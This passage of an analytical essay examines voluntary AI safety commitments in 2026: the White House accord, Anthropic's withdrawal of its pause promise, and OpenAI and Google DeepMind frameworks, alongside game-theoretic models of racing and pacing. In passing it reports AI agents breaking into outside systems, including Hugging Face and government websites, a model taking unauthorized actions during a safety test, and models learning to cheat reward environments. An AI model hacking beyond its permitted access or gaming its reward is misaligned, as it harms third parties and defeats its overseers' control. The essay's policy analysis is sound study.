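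Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

A zero means that the company had disclosed nothing that earned credit. It may have had good security that it preferred not to describe, but a regulator who relies on public information can't tell whether it did. The average score isn't the probability that a company keeps its word, but if a regulator treated it as that probability, the score would fall short of the 62.5% needed in the example above, and the companies would have to promise 9.6 to forestall a rule worth 8.

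At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises. Each said it would publish a safety framework, a policy linking dangerous capabilities in its models to safeguards, before the next summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with safety frameworks in 2025, including some that had signed up after the summit. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but it is much harder to check whether a company would stop at its threshold.

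Governments then turned parts of both pledges into rules. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest new models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, and that law remains in force.

### The accord of September 2026

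The next White House pledge followed a month in which AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On September 29 Trump met technology executives for lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

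The accord describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

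The accord goes further than Responsible Care did at first because it includes an outside auditor. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor. The auditor's findings go to the company's board, so outsiders might never learn of a bad report.

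The accord also has no penalties. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, when a reporter asked why the companies should regulate themselves, answered: "Because they're outstanding people." He gave a better reason in remarks quoted by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, saying that the companies were at stake if something went wrong. That may well deter a company from risking a disaster that the public could trace back to it, but it is a weaker reason to pay for a thorough audit, because nobody outside would notice a careless one.

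A draft bill from June 2026 included the audits and fines that the accord left out. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $365 million. That would take most of the revenue of the smallest companies covered, which earn just over $500 million a year, but it might not change the behavior of a much larger lab.

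### The bill that stalled the same day

Also on September 29, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a mandatory alternative by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can stop. His bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which blocked passage that day.

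The order of events suggests that the accord did not kill the bill. Cruz objected to the bill before the White House released the accord, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He said that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that a federal law also had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Separate talks between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported early that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Trump had also promised the same day not to limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

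Lyon's explanation therefore fits better than pre-emption. A federal law was already unlikely because the president opposed it and the Senate was divided, so the companies didn't have to promise much to avoid one. The government sponsored the accord and gave the companies a lot of publicity.

The accord may still have made inaction easier to defend. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch, afterwards praised the companies' "robust internal controls" and didn't commit to any legislation. The accord could matter more later if members of Congress who might have accepted a law can cite it to tell voters that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

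### Whether pledges prepared the rules

The companies themselves write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. This commits them to nothing, since they name neither a date nor a bill. But a pledge can make a law easier to pass by showing that the law's requirements are practical. Andy Kim, a Democrat who spoke in favor of Warner's bill, cited the steps some companies had taken as well as the incidents they had disclosed.

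Outside audits are the best example. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make developers of the most advanced models publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organizations. According to Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo said that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing. Lau and colleagues report that California went further in early September, setting up systems to certify AI evaluators and register auditors. All of this came before the accord, so it can't have been inspired by it. The earlier pledges may have helped, since the 2023 commitments included outside testing.

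Companies may also lobby for a federal law if it would cost them less than the various state laws it could replace. After Trump signed an order in June 2026 suggesting that companies share new models with the government before release, AI firms hoped the order would strengthen their case for Congress to act, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The June draft bill would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, with the block lasting three years. A voluntary scheme could therefore help bring about a federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

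The pledges seem to have influenced what the rules require more than whether they pass. Safety frameworks and outside testing both began as voluntary practices and were later included in laws or bills. The case that pledges delayed a federal law is weaker, because other obstacles are enough to explain the delay. But American companies have made pledges to the White House since 2023, no comprehensive federal safety law has followed, and nobody can observe what Congress would have done without those pledges.

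A regulator could learn more about a company's intentions by offering to turn its pledge into law word for word. In the example, a company that intends to provide protection worth 5 loses little if the law requires exactly that, while a company that intends to provide nothing loses 5. An honest company might still object to the paperwork, or to the risk that courts would interpret the pledge more strictly than it had meant. Warner's bill was not such a test, because it demanded a new regulator and early access to models, neither of which the companies had promised. A bill containing only the accord's four layers and a penalty for ignoring them would be much closer to one.

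## Safety pledges with thresholds, exceptions and revisions

A lab's safety framework is usually the most detailed promise it has made. In it, the lab promises that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, it will take certain precautions before going further. The value of this promise depends on what triggers it, what the lab must then do, who judges whether a model has met the trigger, what exceptions there are, and who can amend the text.

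One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified strict enough safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

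OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models that takes four weeks. If "several months" means three, the company would have built about three new generations before the halt began, though a second trigger, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, might apply sooner. Everyone who interprets the promise works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

### Why a good promise can be hard to keep

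Someone who benefits from making a promise may later do better by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defenses there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the defenses.

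The government's preferences stay the same throughout, so time inconsistency differs from the type-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, in which a new leader has different preferences.

The same thing can happen in the small game. Suppose Lab A has *t* = 5, Lab B has *t* = 3, and B chooses first. Before B chooses, A would want to bind itself to hold back, since it would then get 4 instead of 2. But once B has held back, A can get 5 by racing. B expects this and races, so both get 2.

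Years may pass between a lab making a promise in a safety framework and having to give something up to keep it. Suppose a lab immediately gains goodwill and recruits worth 3 by promising to pause if a certain trigger is met. It would lose 5 by pausing, and it sees a 40% chance of having to do so. The expected loss is 2, which is less than the gain, so the lab can make the promise in good faith. If the trigger is then met, the lab already has the benefits and faces the full loss of 5. It will want to get out of the promise unless it would lose at least as much by breaking it.

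### The price of an escape clause

An escape clause releases the promiser from its promise in certain circumstances. Suppose the payoff that tempts A to race is normally 5 but rises to 8 in an emergency, which happens one time in five. If A races after promising not to, it loses 2.5. Racing would then yield only 2.5 in normal times, so A keeps its promise, but it yields 5.5 in an emergency, so A races. A therefore holds back 80% of the time, which is enough for B, who needs A to hold back at least two thirds of the time.

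If the promise excuses A in emergencies, A behaves as before but avoids the penalty. A is therefore more willing to sign, and B is no worse off.

All this depends on whether someone can recognize an emergency. If A decides for itself, it will declare one every time, because racing without a penalty gives it a payoff of 5 and holding back gives it 4. If an outside judge decides, B will still hold back as long as the judge wrongly excuses A in no more than one normal case in six.

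Outsiders also learn less from a promise with exceptions. A lab that intended to race would avoid an unconditional promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it, so signing one would be evidence of good intentions. Such a lab might still sign a promise with a wide exception. Observers can easily see when a lab breaks an unconditional promise, but when a lab uses an exception, they may be unable to tell a good reason from an excuse.

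For AI companies, the main dispute is over whether a careless rival counts as an emergency.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to include this commitment, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

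Anthropic had already revised the details several times. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger further tests but no longer automatically require stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it was developing models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of safeguards, it decided that this level need not protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a technical reason each time and also added a trigger for AI that accelerates AI research, but several of these changes made its pledge easier to keep.

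Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went much further. It replaced the promise to pause with three things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic will publicly grade its own progress.
- A Risk Report every three to six months explains how dangerous the company thinks its models are, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.
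- A separate list of recommendations describes what the whole industry should do at each level of capability. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following them alone.

Anthropic retained a promise to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has a very capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and that delay will last until its own precautions are as good as theirs. The promise does not cover a close race against a careless competitor, where Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

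### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is about collective action. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. In the small game, it would be holding back against a racer and would get 0.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the new version. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results didn't prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study had finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but an ambiguous result does little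 to persuade them.

The second reason was that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness and growth than about safety. The third was that no company could provide the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic cited a study by RAND, a research organization, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

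These reasons are better than they might look. A promise that no one can keep isn't much use, and Anthropic pointed out that it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely. That would have kept the wording of the promise but removed its content, perhaps without many people noticing. However, a promise to pause is meant for cases where the safeguards are difficult, since a company that stops only when it can quickly make its model safe gives up little by promising.

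Competition seems to have mattered most. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in the Model Republic newsletter's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted something like this in July 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient" because the investors and computing providers who pay for training wouldn't tolerate a commitment that reduced their returns. This adds outside pressure to the problem of time inconsistency, since even managers who wanted to keep the promise might need money from people who wanted them to break it.

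### Did the promise bind?

Little besides reputation held Anthropic to its promise. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so rivals may get no notice. From October 2024, a footnote in the older policy also allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

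The condition for a pause apparently never arose. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its models had reached the third level, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Because they were ready, it didn't need to pause. It had left the fourth level largely undefined. In version 3.0, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others continued, had "not yet arisen".

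Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due. That isn't the same as breaking it, but a safety promise gives little reassurance if the company withdraws it as the danger grows. The new policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos. The timing shows how close the company was to much more dangerous models when it changed the rules, though not that Mythos would have forced a pause under the old ones.

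The withdrawal is probably weak evidence about Anthropic's type, because a reckless lab would drop a burdensome promise at about this point, and so would a cautious lab that expected its rivals to race. Anthropic dropped the promise openly instead of redefining the levels, which is some evidence of candor. Its voluntary decision to withhold Mythos six weeks later suggests that it was still willing to hold back in at least one case.

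Anthropic has since softened its position slightly. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its commitments don't cover. This statement has no trigger and promises no action, so it is cheap talk. Other revisions were more concrete. One strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Another weakened internal disclosure, since Anthropic now has to show the fully unredacted reports to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

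The company also changed its trigger for automated research twice in less than five months. In February, a model would meet it if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July, AI that greatly accelerated research would not count if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". That is believable, since nobody has measured this before, but a company that can keep adjusting its trigger as its models approach it could easily make mistakes or act in its own interest.

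### What rivals did before and after

Anthropic had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter Frontier Risk. Conditional promises did spread, but publishing a framework is far easier than pausing, and their spread doesn't show that anyone slowed down because Anthropic had promised to.

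It is also hard to blame Anthropic for all the changes other companies made. OpenAI revised its framework to take competitors' behavior into account in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Meta and Google DeepMind published new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, six and seven weeks after Anthropic did. They may have taken Anthropic's retreat as permission, but large companies usually need more than a few weeks to rewrite such a document, and both faced the same competition as Anthropic.

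### The study of July 2026

In July 2026 the radio program Here & Now covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) under the headline *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has published such an index four times.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and organized it under 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, but the institute also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades, and Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+.

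The study's main finding on pledges is that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or voided earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Of the nine companies, only these four and xAI had published a framework, and reviewers thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding" to begin with.

The count covers companies, not clauses, and it groups quite different changes together. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board", yet the panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for its framework, a B−. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long favored aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason to be careful with the grades, but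 it matters less for the count, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new texts.

The panel also wanted companies to return to promising to pause regardless of what competitors do. Whether that would help depends on the competitors, because a lab that binds itself to hold back does badly against a rival that races anyway.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from a year later. The table compares their main clauses.

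| Clause | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, plus lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Promised action | At High, adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable. Security at a recommended level, or another level the company finds adequate |
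| Judge | The Safety Advisory Group recommends and OpenAI's leadership decides | "The appropriate governance function", which the company doesn't name |
| If a competitor is riskier | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under three conditions | The company may count this when deciding whether a risk is acceptable |
| Amendment | The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes | A review at least once a year by unnamed "corporate governance bodies" |

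OpenAI makes the stronger promise, because it names a point at which development itself has to stop. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards against misuse only before the company releases a model externally. The company can develop and use the model internally without them, though it still needs adequate security for the model's weights.

The competitor clauses differ too. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in response to another company's release only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's. The public acknowledgement is especially useful to rivals and regulators, because they would learn that OpenAI had used the exception.

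Google DeepMind's framework treats the other models on the market as one factor in an ordinary judgment about risk, rather than as grounds for a separate exception. The company reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is just as capable and has few safeguards. Likewise, its security can be adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore relax its precautions without announcing that a competitor was the reason.

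The company has a serious argument for this, which is that some safeguards protect society only if every developer adopts them. For example, guarding its own model at great expense achieves little if thieves can steal an equally capable one from another lab. But the argument works best when a rival's model really is as capable and as easy to steal. The company's own staff make that judgment, and the company saves money if they decide that it is.

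OpenAI has already had to apply its top threshold, Critical. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections, according to *Safety overview*.

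A company that only wanted to evade its framework would have called the model High, so the trigger had some force, although the label also advertises the model, as with Mythos. The promised action was weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had promised to halt development only until it specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Since OpenAI alone decides what that standard is, it could end the halt by writing the missing rules.

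### When a competitor clause discourages racing

A promise to hold back that lapses if a rival races can give the rival a reason to hold back too. Suppose the two labs play the small game repeatedly, and Lab B has *t* = 5. If Lab A has promised to hold back whatever happens, B races every time and gets 5 a round. If A holds back only until B races, B can get 4 a round by holding back, or 5 once and then 2 a round by racing. Holding back is then better for B as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

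For this to work, A has to notice quickly. If A takes one extra round to react, B gets 5 twice, and the chance of another round has to be at least 58%. A lab that hides its newest models for months can expect its rivals to react late. B must also care about A's response. A company that is far behind, or that gives its models away, may lose little when the leaders stop being careful.

Weakening its own safeguards is also an odd way for A to punish B. It hurts B only if it makes A faster or A's products more attractive, and it exposes the public to more danger. The penalties in Han and colleagues' model slowed the cheater down, which is much better if someone can impose them.

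### When one defection spreads

The same clause can also spread one company's carelessness to the rest. Suppose four labs each have a 5% chance every year of dropping their safeguards, or of appearing to when they haven't. If the clause lets each lab follow any of the others, and they all do, there is a 54% chance that all four are still careful after three years. If each lab had instead made a flat promise and kept it until it slipped itself, each would have an 86% chance of still being careful. With *t* = 3, the clause would add little deterrence to offset this, because a lab with that value doesn't want to race alone anyway.

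Safeguards can also weaken step by step. Suppose their strength is rated from 0 to 10, the leading labs are at 10, and a newcomer releases an equally capable model at 4. A lab that may match its competitors can go down to 4. A lab that has to stay more protective than its competitors, as OpenAI does, could go down to 5 if it also met its other conditions. If the newcomer then drops to 2, the others can lower their safeguards again. Anthropic feared that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Clauses like these can let those developers set the standard of safety as well.

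Each step may look harmless to the lab that takes it. Suppose the newcomer's model creates a 10% chance of disaster, and every further model with weak safeguards adds 2 percentage points. Three labs might each decide that 2 points is an acceptable addition to an existing danger, but together they would raise it to 16%. OpenAI's condition that the overall risk must not increase would prevent this if the company applied it strictly, but Google DeepMind's reasoning about added risk might not.

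The effect of these pledges therefore depends heavily on what a lab does when it isn't sure how its rivals are behaving. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless a competitor's release justifies a change, but Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence about all of them. If there are four such competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting good enough evidence on each, it will have enough evidence on all four only about 41% of the time.

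Anthropic hopes that its commitments will encourage other developers to demonstrate their precautions in ways outsiders can check. A rival that wants Anthropic to be more careful has some reason to do this, but it can't succeed alone, because a single secretive competitor can release Anthropic from its promise to be more careful.

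## Promises to slow down

Courts won't enforce a lab's promise to slow down, so the lab will keep it only as long as slowing down is in its interest. That depends on how dangerous racing is and how quickly rivals would notice and respond if the lab sped up.

### When pacing can sustain itself

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies, racing and pacing, for firms whose safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. A firm that races develops at full speed whatever happens. Under pacing, once both firms are at the threshold, they advance only as fast as it rises, so they run no risk. If one firm is ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the leader chooses when to stop and wait.

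Suppose firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.15 per period, and their profits grow at 0.1 per period if both race. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Racing creates a constant hazard, a steady chance per period of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A stream of profits that starts at 1 is then worth

1/(discount rate + hazard − growth rate).

Firms that pace together grow at half the racing rate and run no risk, so each firm's profits are worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10. If both race, each firm's profits are worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02 and 7.7 at a hazard of 0.08.

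At 0.08, both firms would rather pace together than race together. Pacing is an equilibrium only if each firm also prefers it to racing on its own. That depends on how much each firm's progress hurts the other. Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit growth by 0.2 and its rival's progress lowers it by 0.1, so that growth is 0.1 when both race, as above. A firm that raced forever against a rival that always paced would get 12.5. The rival would get 4.3, because it would fall behind and could still be hit by the disaster. If the firms had to choose a speed once and for all, this would be a prisoner's dilemma and both would race.

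But the firms can change speed at any time. If one firm starts racing, the other can follow at once, so the first gets 7.7 instead of 12.5 and would have done better to keep pacing. Nobody has to enforce the arrangement. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard isn't too high, a threat to race forever if either firm stops pacing can sustain permanent pacing exactly when each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level along the way. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

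Racing can sustain itself at this hazard for the same reason. Let *g* be the speed of the safety threshold, *α* what a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* what it loses from its rival's progress. The paper's conditions for a constant hazard are as follows.

| Hazard | In the example | What can sustain itself | Worth to each firm if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.05 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing | 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02 |
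| Between the two cutoffs | 0.05 to 0.1 | Either one | 7.7 at a hazard of 0.08 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 0.1 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation | 5.9 at a hazard of 0.12 |

The lower cutoff compares the danger with what a firm gains if both speed up, and the upper cutoff compares it with what a firm gains by speeding up alone. Between them, the extra speed is a bad bargain for the pair but still a good one for each firm if the other is racing. Above the upper cutoff, a firm that is ahead does better by waiting at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because the leader alone creates the danger. (If the hazard rises as firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.)

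Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If the threshold rose at 0.7 of full speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.03 and 0.06. A hazard of 0.08 would then be in the top range, and the firms would depend less on trusting each other.

Pacing has to start early, however, because firms above the threshold remain in danger during a pause until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.08, two firms that are level will pause if safety takes no more than about 2.3 periods to catch up, and otherwise prefer to keep racing.

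This kind of pacing also doesn't preserve anyone's lead, because the firm behind keeps racing until it catches up. If a leader instead asks everyone to slow down from their current positions, the model gives followers no reason to agree.

### Hidden progress and what talk could add

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can't see each other's internal models. Each firm deploys a new model after a fixed delay, and until then the model is hidden from the rival, earns no money and creates no danger. A firm can therefore race in secret for the length of the delay, and its rival can't catch up afterwards because both then go at full speed. In the example, the firms can sustain joint pacing with a delay of up to 8.2 periods at a hazard of 0.08. At a hazard of 0.06, where they have less to fear from a race, the limit is 2.1 periods.

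The firms in the model don't talk to each other, so what talk might add has to be inferred from their payoffs. Suppose each firm either races from the start or paces until it sees the other racing. The table shows, for a hazard of 0.08, how confident a firm must be that its rival will pace before it is willing to pace too.

| Delay before a rival notices | Payoff from racing in secret | Payoff from pacing while the rival races in secret | Confidence needed |
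|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 8.06 | 7.01 | 26% |
| 4 periods | 9.01 | 5.68 | 67% |
| 8 periods | 9.96 | 4.88 | 99% |

An announcement might provide some of this confidence. If rivals notice cheating quickly, it doesn't have to provide much, because trusting the wrong firm does little harm and cheating gains little. If they take eight periods to notice, hardly any statement could be convincing enough. At a hazard of 0.02, talk is useless even if everything is visible, because both firms prefer to race.

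With a delay of four periods, the confidence needed is almost the same as for a lab with *t* = 3 in the small game. The promise also has the same weakness, which is that a firm that intends to race would make it too. Such a firm gets 9.01 if its rival believes it will pace and 7.69 if its rival doesn't.

The assumption that a model is harmless until deployment doesn't fit what happened in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If hidden models are already dangerous, a developer that races in secret gains less than the table suggests, because it faces the danger sooner. Its rival also faces that danger without knowing it.

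### More competitors, and racing at a loss

*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, and disaster becomes more likely. But if a single firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

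This seems to contradict Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise to pause, which was that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Both claims can be true, depending on the rival. A rival that has been cutting corners to keep up can be more careful when its competitor slows down, but one that cares little about safety may take the lead. The model also shows why a lab would benefit from being believed, though it is harder to show how a real lab could make itself believed.

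Firms in this model may keep racing even when the race has a negative expected value. As an invented example, suppose that winning is worth 10 and that every firm loses 12 in a disaster, including any that has dropped out. The chance of disaster is 50% if two firms race and 40% if only one does. When both race, each has a one-in-four chance of winning safely and expects 2.5 − 6 = −3.5. A firm that drops out while the other races expects −0.4 × 12 = −4.8. Both therefore stay in, though both would get 0 if neither raced.

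A company can sincerely warn that the AI race is a mistake while spending billions on it. It can also support rules for the whole industry out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita pointed out, because a rule that slows everyone reduces the pressure to cut corners. Limits on computing power don't always reduce that pressure. When there are few competitors, extra resources may make the race safer, since firms can spend more on safety without falling behind.

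### From an open letter to the first pauses

The small game gives a standard for judging the promises that AI companies made in 2026. If Lab B starts out 60% sure that Lab A is cautious, an action by A will reassure B enough only if a reckless lab would be at most three quarters as likely as a cautious one to take it.

Anthropic's first proposal of the summer doesn't meet this standard. In June it suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading labs would all have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down. These conditions are sensible, but they meant Anthropic gave up nothing by making the proposal. Outsiders had nothing to verify, and a lab that expected its rivals to refuse could have proposed the same thing.

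The next statement came from employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It had 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies at one count, and 1,386 by September. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

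Anyone could check who had signed, but the letter didn't commit a company to any particular speed. Its signatories asked for tools that would make it possible to slow down later, so a company could endorse it while planning to race until those tools existed. Executives risked almost nothing by signing. Junior employees risked slightly more, though their employer's own endorsement soon made that risk very small.

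The letter may still have created common knowledge in a way that a private conversation couldn't. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge means everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is willing to pace may race because it thinks its rival expects a race. A public list of names can weaken that expectation on both sides at once. It also shows executives that many of the people they depend on are worried, which could make reckless racing less attractive if some of those people would quit over it.

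Then two companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. In one, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Each lab lost weeks of training during its pause while its competitors continued. But a reckless lab might well have paused too. Both companies traced the behavior partly to their reinforcement learning environments, in which models learn by trial and error to earn a reward and sometimes learn to cheat instead. Fixing those environments improves their products, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. The length of a pause is therefore better evidence of caution than the pause itself. A reckless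 lab would restart as soon as it had fixed the fault, so any further weeks would count in a lab's favor, but outsiders can't tell when the fault was fixed.

Both companies asked METR to review the incidents. A review could establish what went wrong, but it wouldn't necessarily confirm how much training had stopped, or for how long. Anthropic also announced its pause only after it was over, so the pause can't have reassured rivals at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictability matters because a rival that learns about a pause in advance can adjust its own plans.

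### The September essay

On September 12 Amodei published his first essay on pacing, which proposed three steps. Anthropic committed to only the first, access for embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with the government's help where the law made this difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

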